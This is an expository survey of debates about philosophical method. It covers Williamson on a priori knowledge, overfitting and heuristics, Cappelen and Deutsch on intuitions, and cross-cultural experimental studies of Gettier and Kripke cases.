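Boghossian (2020), in *Do We Have Reason to Doubt the Importance of the Distinction*, asks why imagining a single red volume of *Who's Who* should entitle Norman to conclude that all of them are red, when seeing one would not. Suppose Norman remembers that all the taxis he saw in London were the same dark colour, but not whether it was black, brown or navy blue. He could not find out by imagining a taxi and noting its colour.

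Boghossian concludes that Norman must have reason to believe that volumes of *Who's Who* have a typical colour and that the one he imagined is typical. Boghossian doubts that Norman could have such reasons unless he remembered what the volumes look like. Norman need not remember any particular volume, just as people can recall what a frog looks like without remembering any particular frog, but his information would still come from past observation. To generalise about crimson, Norman needs similar background beliefs about how shades of colour are related, but people normally have those a priori, so the difference between the two cases reappears.

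Williamson replied that it is unprincipled to accept that Norman knows about crimson but deny that he knows about the books, and that anyone who denies both must explain in some other way how people know such facts about colour. In *Williamson on the Distinction between the A Priori and the A Posteriori* (2020), Boghossian denies that he has to explain this, because he was only testing Williamson's argument. He adds that hardly anyone finds out the colour of a book by imagining it, so the example shows little about a posteriori knowledge in general.

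Melis and Wright ask what stops Norman from drawing the converse conclusion, that all red things are crimson, if the red thing he imagines happens to be crimson. Williamson says only that various mental mechanisms could prevent this mistake. Melis and Wright think he needs to say which, because the missing details might reveal a difference between the two cases.

Melis and Wright offer what they consider a better example, "All squares are diamonds". Norman pictures a square, turns it through 45 degrees and sees a diamond. If he did the same with a paper square, he could reasonably conclude that all squares are diamonds, and Wright says that anyone who felt a need to test more squares would seem idiotic. If he looked at a real volume of *Who's Who*, he could not draw a conclusion about the colour of the other volumes unless he had reason to think that the publisher always uses the same one,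 and only observation could give him that reason. Melis and Wright see no reason why this difference should disappear when the objects are imaginary. They compare turning the square to a simple proof, which guarantees a true conclusion if done correctly, and imagining the book to an experiment.

Williamson can explain why imagining a book might be better than seeing one. The book Norman imagines may reflect every book he has ever seen, while the book on the table is only one example. But that makes the image look like a record of his observations, which is Boghossian's point. Williamson answers that Norman may have kept only a skill from those observations.

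Whether a skill is enough to justify a belief depends partly on a wider dispute about *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no reason to think the process reliable. A reliabilist can therefore say that Norman's skill justifies his belief about the books. Boghossian rejects reliabilism. Melis and Wright suspect that Williamson's argument depends on something like it, although he presents the argument as neutral. They also ask why he concludes from philosophers' failure to define knowledge that it is too basic to define, but from their failure to define the a priori that it is unimportant.

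The critics seem right that Norman's two pieces of knowledge are supported differently. But this does not show that judgements about philosophical cases are like turning the square. A reader who judges that Smith does not know has no procedure that guarantees the answer. If she is right, it may be because she has long practice in judging what people know, which is the kind of explanation Williamson gives.

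### Checking a proof

Williamson returned to the question in 2024, arguing that if knowledge by mathematical proof is not a priori, too little is a priori for the category to matter.

A mathematician writes down a long proof without knowing whether it is correct. The next morning she checks every step and finds that it is. She now knows the theorem, and by the usual standards she knows it a priori. But she checked the proof by looking at it. At one point she saw "If A, C" and "A" on the page, followed by "C", and recognised an instance of modus ponens. Williamson compares this to a chess grandmaster recognising a pattern of pieces on a board. The mathematician learned to recognise patterns in formulas through experience, and she uses the same ability whether she sees a formula or imagines one.

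One might reply that she could in principle have done it all in her head. Williamson answers that many proofs are too long for this, and that even imagining a formula relies on the same visual skills. Another reply is that the real proof is abstract and the written symbols only give her access to it. Williamson objects that checking a formal proof means checking the form of its symbols, which is why a computer can do it. For example, "C" does not follow by modus ponens from "Fx" and "Fy → C", because "x" and "y" are different letters, even though neither stands for anything in particular.

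Boghossian had already answered a similar example, in which a mathematician reads someone else's proof. If she trusts the author at any point, her knowledge rests partly on testimony and is a posteriori. If she does not, she has to recognise for herself that each step follows, and then her reasoning justifies the conclusion. Boghossian sees no third possibility in which sight justifies it. This is a good reply for a single step, because anyone who is justified in believing "A" and "If A, C" can work out "C" without seeing it written down. It is less convincing for a 200-page proof, since nobody can survey the whole of it without trusting her eyes and notes.

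Williamson also gives an evolutionary argument. A special faculty for detecting necessary truths would use energy and do little for survival, so people more likely do logic and philosophy with abilities that evolved for other purposes. He admits that this is not decisive, because such a faculty might have been a by-product of something useful.

Williamson says none of this makes him a follower of Quine, because empiricists play down what is innate, while he allows that people may be born with a rich mental structure, such as a capacity for language, and that what they come to know may depend on both that structure and their experience. He seems to have shown that a priori knowledge uses ordinary abilities. But even if people use the same abilities for a proof and a picture of a book, only the proof guarantees its conclusion.

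### Philosophy as model-building

Williamson has also come to think that philosophers rely too heavily on single counterexamples. Biologists and economists rarely find laws without exceptions. They build simplified models, which they know to be false in some respects, and replace them with better ones. He thinks philosophers can make progress this way too. He recommends that they choose between theories by inference to the best explanation, comparing how well each theory fits the evidence, how much it explains and how simple it is. Verdicts on cases are part of the evidence, but one conflicting verdict does not automatically defeat a good theory.

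In *Biting Bullets*, Daniel Greco describes a model of this kind, which represents a person's beliefs as the set of possibilities she has not ruled out. Before she learns anything about the roll of a fair die, she leaves open six results, each with a probability of 1/6. When she learns that the result is prime, only 2, 3 and 5 remain, each with a probability of 1/3, and we can work out which bets she should now accept.

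An obvious counterexample to the model is someone who is unsure whether 4 is prime, whom it cannot represent. We could add possibilities in which 4 is prime, so that she could leave 4 open after hearing that the result is prime. But then we could no longer predict her beliefs about the die or her bets from the news that the result is prime, and would have to specify them separately. Greco thinks it is better to keep the simpler model, which explains some things, than to adopt one that fits every case but has no explanatory value.

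In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a draft chapter, Williamson uses models to support the verdict that justified true belief is not knowledge. He assumes, as a simplification, that anyone with a justified belief in one claim also has a justified belief in any "either ... or" claim that includes it. Suppose Smith is justified in believing the falsehood "Jones owns a Ford", and Brown is in Barcelona. Smith then has a justified true belief that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, even if he has no idea where Brown is. This is Gettier's second case. If knowledge were justified true belief, Smith would know this, along with every other "either ... or" claim that joins a falsehood he is justified in believing to an unrelated truth. Williamson thinks the word "know" is unlikely to refer to such an artificial category. The argument does not depend on anyone's reaction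 to the coins, so it gives the verdict some independent support.

### Rules of thumb that everyone shares

In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Williamson concedes that judgements about cases often come from *heuristics*, quick rules of thumb that are usually right. For example, we sniff food to check whether it is still good, but this sometimes fails because food can go bad without smelling bad.

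In *Heuristics*, a draft of the first chapter, Williamson (2023) describes the persistence heuristic, which says that small changes don't matter. If a story says that Mary was in London and then took a step, readers assume that she is still in London. They are nearly always right, and nobody could keep track of the world without making such assumptions. But applying the rule repeatedly leads to absurd results. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, so by repeating the rule we would conclude that he could lose all his hair without becoming bald.

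Another heuristic is to add up reasons as if they were weights on a scale. Suppose someone draws a whole number from 1 to 12. A trustworthy informant tells you that it is 2, 4, 6 or 7, which is a good reason to guess that it is even. A second trustworthy informant tells you that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12, which by itself is an equally good reason. Together the two reports show that the number is 7, which is odd.

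Williamson infers that some famous counterexamples are "fool's counterexamples", which seem convincing only because a heuristic has gone wrong. He has long held that a precise number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, although nobody can know what it is. Most people find this incredible, and he can now attribute their reaction to the persistence heuristic.

Unlike the experimental critics, Williamson worries that if all humans share a heuristic, they may all make the same mistake. Agreement between cultures would then not show that a judgement is correct. He does not think this justifies general scepticism. Vision also depends on heuristics, which is why there are optical illusions, but scientists have learned to use their eyes while guarding against particular errors.

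### Theories that fit the errors too

Like the critics, Williamson thinks that a philosopher who drops a theory after one unfavourable verdict will probably reject some true theories. He calls this method "error-fragile", a term he borrows from Alexander and Weinberg, and he takes his remedy from statistics.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose that y is always equal to x, and a scientist measures y when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. She gets 0, 1, 2 and, because of a mistake, 4. A straight line cannot pass through all four points, but a more complicated curve can:

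y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6

If she uses this curve to predict y when x is 6, she gets 26, although the true value is 6. The straight line that best fits her four measurements predicts 7.6. The curve does worse because it fits the mistake as well as the correct measurements. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. A model with enough adjustable parts can fit any data, so fitting it never shows her that some of the data are wrong.

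Williamson thinks this happened to the theory of knowledge after 1963. Philosophers added further conditions to justified true belief. One was that the belief must not rest on a false belief, as Smith's does. Others then described a driver who sees a real barn in an area full of convincing barn fronts. Her belief does not rest on a false one, but many philosophers judged that she does not know she is looking at a barn. More conditions and counterexamples followed, and Williamson compares the result to the circles that ancient astronomers kept adding to the orbits of the planets.

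Williamson rejects using the same reasoning to rescue the original definition by blaming Gettier's verdict on a faulty heuristic. A defender of the definition would have to identify the heuristic, give independent evidence that people use it, and show that it produces the verdict. She would also have to explain why "know" refers to justified true belief when people do not use the word that way. Williamson knows of no promising attempt to do this. He concludes that knowledge probably has no correct definition of the kind philosophers were looking for.

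The statistical argument also gives a partial answer to BonJour, who asked the followers of Quine why a simple theory is more likely to be true. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that simple theories tend to predict better because they are less likely to fit errors in the data. But the argument works best for random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next. If everyone shares a heuristic, its errors follow a pattern, and a simple theory might fit that pattern very well. In such cases, preferring simple theories will not expose the mistake, so someone has to identify the heuristic. Williamson agrees that psychologists will eventually have to test for the heuristics he proposes.

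Modern AI systems seem to be a counterexample to the warning about complexity, because they predict well despite having enormous numbers of parameters. Greco reports Williamson's answer that philosophers usually want understanding, not just predictions, and that such systems do not provide it. But if prediction is not the main aim, the better predictions of simple models are a weaker reason to prefer simple theories in philosophy.

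Greco (2025), reviewing the book in *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, calls Williamson a "paradigmatic bullet biter", someone who accepts strange consequences for the sake of a simple theory. In a discussion of the review at Leiter Reports, *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* (2025), philosophers raised several objections. Williamson has long held that a person's evidence is what she knows, so it cannot be false. He now calls verdicts on cases "data", which can be false. One commenter thinks that no one, including scientists, distinguishes evidence from data in this way. That seems too strong, because scientists do speak of erroneous data. Another points out that a sceptic who used to call our evidence unreliable can now say the same about our data. This is a real difficulty, because a philosopher often cannot tell which of her verdicts are knowledge and which are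 merely data.

A third objection is that if nearly all competent speakers use a word in a certain way, linguists normally take this to show what the word means, not that the speakers are mistaken. Williamson accepts that heuristics help determine what words mean, but he argues that if a heuristic leads to contradictory verdicts, no meaning could make all of them true.

Another commenter suggests that it is sometimes best not to choose. A geometer who doubts Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, but has never heard of any other geometry, might be more reasonable to suspend judgement than to accept Euclid because she has nothing better. A philosopher might do the same if the only simple theory available has many apparent counterexamples.

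### Cases far from everyday practice

According to Melis and Wright's summary, Williamson speculates that imagination is reliable because it evolved to alert our ancestors to dangers and opportunities, and so had to stay close to reality. A person chooses what to suppose, and the imagined events then unfold without her control, much as they would in real life. This account gives a reason to trust imagination about situations like those in which it developed. Williamson himself says that reliability is "local, not global" and that heuristics tend to be right in normal cases.

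If the hiker tried to imagine a rock falling on the Moon, she would probably picture it falling too fast, because she has only seen rocks fall on Earth. She could discover her mistake by watching a film from the Moon. Norman became skilful because people corrected him when he used "crimson" wrongly. People also find out fairly often that they were wrong about what someone knew, so they have had some training for the Gettier case. But nobody has found out whether a nation organised like a brain has experiences, so no one could have learned from mistakes about it.

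Williamson's later method offers a way round this problem. Philosophers can give less weight to verdicts on remote cases, choose the theory that best explains the ordinary ones, and accept what it implies about the rest. Scientists do something similar when they apply a well-tested theory where they cannot take measurements. But theories that match on ordinary cases can differ sharply on remote ones. The scientist's line and her curve differ by less than half a unit between 0 and 3, but by more than 18 at 6. A philosopher who wants to know what is true in every possible case but cannot trust her verdicts on the remote ones has to rely heavily on simplicity to choose between such theories.

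## Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

Herman Cappelen, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), and Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), think that the experimental critics and most of their opponents mistakenly assume that philosophers treat intuitions as evidence. In their view, philosophers support their verdicts on cases with arguments, so surveys of intuitions do not challenge the method philosophers actually use.

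Cappelen, in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, complains that nobody had made a careful case for the shared assumption that philosophers rely on intuitions. If someone claimed that philosophers eat carrots while writing about thought experiments, and began to study the effects of the carrots, readers would first want evidence that philosophers eat them. Cappelen therefore looked for evidence in philosophers' texts, and concluded that philosophers do not use the word "intuitive" to name a source of evidence.

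Cappelen looked for signs that a writer is judging intuitively, whatever words she uses. Her verdict might come with a distinctive conscious experience, rest only on her grasp of the concepts, or support other claims while needing no support itself. Cappelen counted any one of these as enough, and reports that he found none in the famous examples he examined. But it is hard to tell whether a writer thinks her verdict needs no support. If she gives no reason, she may think that none is needed, or that her readers already know the reason. Cappelen accuses his opponents of making this feature impossible to detect, but the same difficulty makes it hard for him to show that the feature is absent.

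Deutsch distinguishes having an intuition from what the intuition is about. According to Chudnoff's *The Reality of the Intuitive*, Deutsch accepts that Gettier used the claim that Smith does not know as evidence against the definition of knowledge, but denies that Gettier used the fact that this claim seems true to people. Deutsch also allows that an intuition may cause a philosopher's belief. Similarly, a mathematician might first believe a theorem because of a dream, but only the proof justifies it.

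### Gettier's reasons

After telling the story of the coins, Gettier writes that "it is equally clear" that Smith lacks knowledge of the claim he deduced. He adds, after the word "for", that the coins in Smith's pocket make the belief true, while Smith bases it on the coins in Jones's. Deutsch reads everything after "for" as an argument for the claim that Smith does not know. Chudnoff replies that words like "clearly" can plausibly be read as signs that a writer is relying on intuition.

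Sękowski (2022), in *Concept Revision, Concept Application and the Role of Intuitions in Gettier Cases*, writes out the argument that Deutsch finds, roughly as follows:

1. Smith holds his belief because he believes that Jones has ten coins in his pocket and will get the job.
2. The belief is true because Smith has ten coins in his pocket and will get the job.
3. If someone knows something, some of the facts that led her to believe it also make it true.
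4. So Smith does not know.

Gettier states the first two lines, but Sękowski has to add the third to make the conclusion follow. This counts somewhat against Deutsch. Gettier began his paper by listing two general assumptions about justification. If he had also been relying on a general principle about knowledge, we would expect him to list that too.

Line 3 is also false as it stands. A cook who puts a pan of water on a lit stove knows that the water will boil, but the boiling has not happened yet, so it did not lead to her belief. Someone could repair the principle, but would probably test the new version against more cases. After 1963 philosophers proposed and rejected many conditions on knowledge, but most still agreed that Smith does not know. They seem to have been surer of the verdict than of any principle that would support it.

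Horvath (2023), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, defends Deutsch with Gettier's second case, in which Smith believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. The belief is true only because Brown happens to be there, "by the sheerest coincidence". Horvath takes this phrase to give Gettier's main reason for denying that Smith has knowledge, which is that his belief is true by luck. Epistemologists still give this reason. But the phrase is part of the story, and Gettier does not say that he is offering it as a reason. Luck also does not always rule out knowledge. Someone who happens to look out of the window as a deer runs past knows that there was a deer. A philosopher has to compare cases to say which kind of luck rules out knowledge.

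### Kripke on Gödel and Schmidt

Kripke argued against the theory that a name refers to whoever best fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. If the theory were right, people who say "Gödel" would be referring to Schmidt. Kripke responds, "But it seems to me that we are not. We simply are not."

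This time Kripke does not follow his verdict with a reason introduced by "for". Since experimenters have reported that speakers in Hong Kong tend to give the opposite verdict, it matters whether he supports his own with an argument elsewhere. Deutsch thinks he does, and the best candidates come in the next few pages, where Kripke discusses real mistakes. Many people know the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic, which Kripke had heard were first discovered by Richard Dedekind. According to the theory, these people have been talking about Dedekind all along, and they state a trivial truth when they say that Peano discovered the axioms. Yet a historian who told them about Dedekind would be correcting a mistake about Peano.

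The comparison supports the verdict on Gödel, because the two cases have the same structure and the Peano case is not exotic. But Kripke supports one case judgement with another. He answers the suggestion that these people have been talking about Dedekind by saying, "But you were not." He adds in a footnote that the theory turns a misconception into a trivial truth, but this too assumes that they are mistaken about Peano.

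Kripke also gives a different kind of argument, against defending the theory by saying that "Gödel" means "the man to whom people attribute the proof". He argues that people attribute the proof to Gödel by using his name, so the name must already refer to him. If everyone used the name with only that meaning, nothing would settle who the man was. No survey of verdicts could refute this argument, but it rules out only one way of repairing the theory and does not show that "Gödel" refers to Gödel in the original story.

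In *What Kripke Should have Said*, Stanley (2008) points out that the Gödel story is only one of Kripke's many arguments against the theory. This may save Kripke's conclusion, but a critic can answer that philosophers with enough other arguments would lose little by giving up such stories.

Kripke's remark that intuitive content is "very heavy evidence in favor of anything" looks like a counterexample to Deutsch's account. Deutsch replies that Kripke was answering people who doubted that the notion of a necessary property makes sense, so he meant the intuitive content of a notion, not a judgment about a hypothetical case. Deutsch is right about the context, but "anything" extends beyond it, and the passage hardly shows that Kripke gave intuitions no weight elsewhere.

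### What the reasons rest on

Cappelen thinks that readers can judge such cases because they know many things that they have never put into words. You know that more than 32,184 people live in Belgium, even if you have never thought about it. In the same way, people know a great deal about how names work. Kripke mentions a man who can say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" but still uses the name to refer to Feynman. Readers who agree that he refers to Feynman can usually give reasons. They might compare him with others who use the names of people they know little about, or say that people would blame him if he said false things about Feynman. An opponent can then question those reasons, for example by denying that blame is a good guide to what a name refers to.

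This is close to Williamson's view that judging cases is an ordinary skill, and it is plausible for names. But Cappelen concedes that "the justification isn't transparent to us", which is the kind of situation that worries Weinberg. A reader who cannot tell what her verdict is based on may also not know whether an irrelevant detail influenced it. Calling the source tacit knowledge instead of intuition does not solve this problem.

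Chudnoff argues that philosophers may rely on intuitions without mentioning them, so the lack of any mention proves little. A chemist may likewise write that a liquid turned blue without adding that she saw it turn blue, though seeing it is what justifies her claim. If philosophers argue for their verdicts, we can ask what supports their premises, what supports that further support, and so on. Chudnoff thinks this chain has to end somewhere, and that it must end in intuitions because perception cannot justify claims about what knowledge requires. Followers of Quine would reject the claim about perception.

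Deutsch replies that every kind of belief raises this question, so it is not a special problem for philosophical method. He adds that if philosophers need intuitions only for their premises, the critics have still studied the wrong judgements. Horvath agrees. Almost all the experiments concern particular cases, and hardly any test general principles, such as the principle that an accidentally true belief is not knowledge.

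Basing verdicts about cases on general principles may not help philosophers much. Sękowski cites work by psychologists who ask people general questions about knowledge, such as whether it has to be certain. The answers vary with culture and gender, and the gender differences are much larger than any in judgements about particular cases. The principles might therefore be less stable than the verdicts they are meant to support.

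Sękowski suggests, as one possible interpretation, that line 3 of Gettier's argument is a proposal about what philosophers' concept of knowledge should require. In football, similarly, spectators may disagree about whether the ball crossed the line, but the sport's governing body can also discuss what *should* count as a goal. If line 3 is such a proposal, philosophers who know the debate are well placed to make it, and disagreement among other people matters less. But Gettier concluded that a definition was false, not that a different concept would be more useful, and Sękowski does not claim that Gettier would accept this interpretation.

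### Arguments or pointers

Chudnoff also doubts that the remarks philosophers make about their verdicts are always arguments. His example is Keith Lehrer's story of Mr. Truetemp. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, and he accepts them. Lehrer judges that Truetemp does not know the temperature, although a reliable process produced his belief. Lehrer explains that Truetemp does not know why the thoughts occur to him or that they are nearly always correct.

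Deutsch reads this explanation as Lehrer's argument. Chudnoff thinks it would be a bad one, because Lehrer's opponents would not accept the explanation as a reason. They hold that a reliable process is enough for knowledge, whether or not the believer knows about it. Chudnoff compares Lehrer to someone showing a friend the well-known drawing that can be seen as either an old woman or a young one. Saying that the old woman's nose is the young woman's jaw does not prove that there is a young woman in the picture, but it helps the friend see her. On this reading, Lehrer is helping his readers have the intuition.

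Experiments on whether arguments change people's verdicts do not settle which reading is right. Horvath describes a study by Tomasz Wysocki in which arguments for and against ascribing knowledge made no significant difference to verdicts on a stopped-clock case. If this held generally, philosophers' arguments might be rationalisations of verdicts they had already reached. But Wysocki's argument for ascribing knowledge was weak, because it appealed only to the belief's practical usefulness. Horvath and Alex Wiegmann repeated the study with a better argument and found an effect. In a further experiment with three cases, they presented the arguments as a conversation between friends, and participants' verdicts clearly shifted in response. These results show that arguments can change verdicts, but Chudnoff would expect the same results if the remarks helped people to see something.

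### The experimental argument without intuitions

The critics can state their argument without mentioning intuitions. Machery does so by treating verdicts about cases as ordinary judgements. *The Method(s) of Cases* (Maynes 2021) discusses his definition of the method, on which philosophers use it if they treat a response to a case as evidence that the response is correct. If such judgements vary with irrelevant factors, there is a problem whether or not they count as intuitions.

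Deutsch would answer that disagreement with a well-supported verdict does not matter when the people who disagree have not considered the reasons for it. This is sometimes right, as the Monty Hall problem shows. A contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers her the chance to switch. Switching doubles her chance of winning, because her first choice is right only one time in three and switching wins in every other case. Most people think that switching makes no difference, but a survey showing this would not cast doubt on the proof.

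Gettier's verdict does not have this kind of support. The facts he mentions after "for" are in the story, so participants in a study have read them. Someone who judges that Smith knows has not missed a step in a proof. She may reject the principle in line 3, and Deutsch would then have to defend that principle.

It is also unclear how often philosophers argue for their verdicts. Horvath names BonJour and the moral philosopher Frances Kamm as writers who openly rely on intuitions, and accepts that nobody knows what proportion of philosophers do so. In a survey he cites, fewer than 30% of philosophers agreed that intuitions are essential to justification in philosophy, though he points out that such answers may not show what philosophers do in practice. In his earlier paper *Mischaracterization reconsidered*, Horvath argues that all the existing replies to Cappelen and Deutsch fail. He is right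 that their critics have not produced studies of texts nearly as detailed as theirs. But a text can at most show how its author defended a conclusion, and later readers may have better or worse reasons for accepting it.

### Different uses of a case

Philosophers also use cases for purposes other than supporting a verdict. Maynes argues that there are several methods of cases and that experimental results affect them differently.

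Even philosophers who treat verdicts as evidence may give them little weight. Ned Block used the example of a nation organised like a brain to argue against functionalism, but only on the conditions that there was no independent reason to believe that the nation has a mind and no way to explain away the apparent absurdity of the idea. Evidence that judgements about the nation are unstable would weaken his argument, but it would not show that he rejects a theory because of a single verdict.

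Other writers use people's responses to learn about the people who give them. Paul Robinson and John Darley argue that people in many cultures think criminals should get the punishment they deserve, and that a legal system that ignored this would lose public trust. Their argument requires this view of punishment to be widespread, whether or not it is true, so a survey is the right kind of evidence.

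A case may also just make an argument easier to follow. In an article on abortion, Judith Jarvis Thomson describes someone who wakes up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use her body for nine months. One can read the story as evidence that she is permitted to disconnect herself. Maynes suggests that one can also read it as illustrating the distinction between a right to life and a right to be kept alive by someone else, a distinction that Thomson would then have to defend by argument. On the second reading, disagreement about the violinist would matter much less.

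Finally, a case may remind readers of something that everyone in a discussion already accepts. Cappelen thinks many verdicts work this way. Machery objects that assuming something does not give anyone a reason to believe it. Maynes accepts this but says such cases are only meant to show people what they already agree on. He adds that experiments can reveal when an assumption is less widely shared than philosophers think.

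### How much of the challenge survives

Even if Cappelen and Deutsch are right about what philosophers do, the critics lose only part of their case. They can no longer say that an unstable verdict discredits every argument that mentions it, and must find out what else supports the conclusion. For instance, survey findings from Hong Kong do not affect Kripke's charge of circularity.

The Gettier and Gödel verdicts are more exposed to experimental criticism, because the reasons philosophers give for them ultimately depend on other case judgements or on principles tested against cases. Studies of a single story cannot discredit all of this support, so a critic would also have to show that judgements about the related cases are unstable. People who say that "Gödel" refers to Schmidt, for example, might still agree that a historian can correct a mistake about Peano. Kripke could then use the second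 judgement to argue against the first. If they also said that "Peano" refers to Dedekind, he would have much less to appeal to.

Horvath recommends that philosophers almost always argue for their verdicts, however obvious those verdicts seem to them. When two philosophers have only conflicting intuitions, the discussion tends to stop, whereas a stated reason gives an opponent something to examine. This is good advice even if Deutsch is wrong about Gettier. Following it would also make the experimenters' work more useful, because they could test the premises a philosopher relies on.

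## Whether judgements differ between cultures, genders and ages

In 2001 Weinberg, Nichols and Stich told students at Rutgers University about Bob, whose friend Jill has owned a Buick for many years. Bob therefore believes that Jill has an American car. He has not heard that the Buick was stolen, or that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

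| Students' background | Number | "Really knows" | "Only believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 26% | 74% |
| East Asian | 23 | 57% | 43% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 61% | 39% |

Most Western students gave the philosophers' answer, but most other students did not. If this reflected a real difference between cultures, the case against the old definition of knowledge would depend on a judgement that much of the world rejects.

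### What became of the Gettier difference

The two Asian groups were so small that if two or three people in each had answered differently, neither would have had a majority for "really knows". Machery, Stich and colleagues add in *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015) that the students lived in the United States and read the story in English, so their answers are weak evidence about how people judge knowledge in Bengali or Japanese.

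The manuscript *Cross-Cultural Universality of Knowledge Attribution* lists three independent attempts to repeat the 2001 result, by Jennifer Nagel, by Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, and by Hamid Seyedsayamdost. None of them found the difference. Nagel had a theoretical reason to expect this, since she argues that people judge what others know using a general capacity to understand other minds, which all humans share. Stich rejected her argument in *Do Different Groups Have Different Epistemic Intuitions?* (2013), arguing that she had misdescribed the psychological research behind it. The failed replications count against the 2001 result whether or not he is right about that.

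Stich also helped run the largest tests of his own early finding. For the 2015 study, he and his colleagues surveyed 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. They analysed the answers of the 245 who thought that the believers in the stories had good grounds for their beliefs. One story was the Mary Jones case, in which Paul believes that his wife is in hospital and is right only by luck.

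The researchers first asked participants whether Paul knew. They then asked them to choose between saying that he knew and saying that he felt as if he knew but did not actually know. They added the second question because people sometimes say "she knew" to describe how things seemed to someone, as in "she just knew she would win, and then she lost".

On the second question, between 65% and 95% of participants in every country denied knowledge, and the countries did not differ. But on the plain question, most of the Indian participants, who spoke Bengali, said that the believer knew. Machery and colleagues attribute this to the Bengali verb *jáná*, which does not always distinguish knowing from believing, so the Bengali speakers may have been answering a slightly different question.

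In a larger study, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (2017), Machery, Stich and colleagues gave Paul's story to 2,838 people at 24 sites in 23 countries, in 17 languages, and analysed 2,230 of the responses. On the contrasting question, a majority at 23 of the 24 sites, usually between 70% and 90%, said that Paul only thought he knew. Those 23 sites included a community of the Nasa people in Colombia, who do not live in an industrial society. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to support a conclusion.

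Answers to the plain question were again less uniform. Most participants in Britain, the United States, Brazil, China and South Korea said that Paul did not know, but most in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon said that he did. At many other sites the answers were close to even. Machery and colleagues found no geographical or linguistic pattern in the variation.

How much the study proves therefore depends on the contrasting question, which might encourage people to deny knowledge. Paul was wrong about something, since he drove to the wrong hospital, and the second option gives participants an easy way to say so. The 2015 study eases this worry somewhat. It included a control story about a man looking at a red table in good light, and participants in all four countries were much less likely to say that he merely felt as if he knew, so the wording alone does not produce the answer. But the 2017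 survey had no such control, so it is stronger evidence that people in many cultures *can* separate knowledge from justified true belief than that their everyday word for knowing always does so.

Other research has tested whether people in different cultures share stranger judgements, which parents are unlikely to teach their children. Americans are much more willing to say that a woman knows an animal is a zebra after looking at it than that she knows a lottery ticket will lose, although the ticket is almost certain to lose. *Cross-Cultural Universality of Knowledge Attribution* reports the same pattern in Korea and Taiwan. On a scale from −7 (confident that she does not know) to 7 (confident that she does), Korean participants averaged −4.3 for the ticket and 1.4 for a zebra at the zoo, and Taiwanese participants averaged −4.65 and 2.4.

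The manuscript also covers an effect of morality on judgements about knowledge. In one story, Sam pumps water to some farms after hearing that it may contain a chemical that will kill the crops. The crops do die, but because of a fungus in his pump. Americans tend to say that Sam knew the crops would die. If the chemical and the fungus help the crops instead, they tend to say that he did not know. Koreans showed this difference in all three of the researchers' stories, but in China it was statistically significant in only one. The manuscript treats this as a minor variation on a universal pattern, which seems to understate the difference between the countries.

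### Names and zebras

The other founding study concerned Kripke's verdict that people who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel if he had stolen his proof from Schmidt. In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) expected East Asians to disagree, because psychologists such as Richard Nisbett had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes. On Kripke's view, a name refers to whoever is at the start of the chain of speakers who passed it on, so causal history matters more than fitting a description.

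The researchers gave 31 American and 41 Hong Kong students two stories of this kind, one about a Chinese astronomer. Students scored a point each time they agreed with Kripke. The Americans averaged 1.13 points out of 2 and the Hong Kong students 0.63, so about 57% of the American answers and 32% of the Hong Kong answers agreed with Kripke.

The same students read two stories modelled on another of Kripke's examples, in which nobody fits the description. The biblical Jonah, for instance, might have been a real man who was never inside a fish. The groups did not differ in their answers to these stories. Machery and colleagues suggest that the stories may have been too long, or that people everywhere are reluctant to say that a speaker is talking about nobody. But they had predicted a difference in both kinds of story and found it in only one, so the evidence for the difference is stronger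 than the evidence for explaining it in terms of causes and similarity.

That difference has held up better in later studies than the one about Gettier cases. When Noah van Dongen and colleagues combined the follow-up studies in a 2020 meta-analysis, a gap between East Asian and Western answers remained. But cultural difference is only part of the problem for Kripke, because more than four in ten of the American answers in the original study also went against his view.

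One of the 2001 results about knowledge has also been replicated. Participants read that Mike sees a zebra at the zoo and says that it is a zebra, and that zoo authorities *could* disguise a mule so well that visitors would not notice. They were then asked whether Mike really knows that the animal is a zebra. In 2001 Indian students were more likely than Western students to say that he does. Twenty years later another team, which had registered its methods and prediction in advance, put the question to 204 people in India and 211 white Americans. About 56% of the Indians and 42% of the Americans said that Mike knows.

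Mike is not right by luck, so this is not a Gettier case. Nobody has disguised anything, and the story only reminds the reader that he could have been wrong. The researchers suggest that Western philosophers have taken doubts about the senses more seriously than classical Indian philosophers did. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it, and few of the people who answer online questionnaires have read Descartes or the Nyaya philosophers. The 14-point gap between the groups is also small compared with the disagreement within each, since both split almost evenly.

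### Gender, age and temperament

Florian Cova and colleagues organised a project to rerun 40 experimental-philosophy studies, and about three quarters of the results replicated. Differences between groups of people were less likely to replicate than effects produced by changing a story's content.

Supposed gender differences proved especially hard to replicate. Wesley Buckwalter and Stich had collected evidence that men and women judge some philosophical cases differently. They speculated that this might help to explain why so few women stay in philosophy, since a female student whose verdicts kept differing from her teacher's might conclude that she was no good at the subject. In 2015 Toni Adleberg, Morgan Thompson and Eddy Nahmias retested fourteen of these differences and could not reproduce them.

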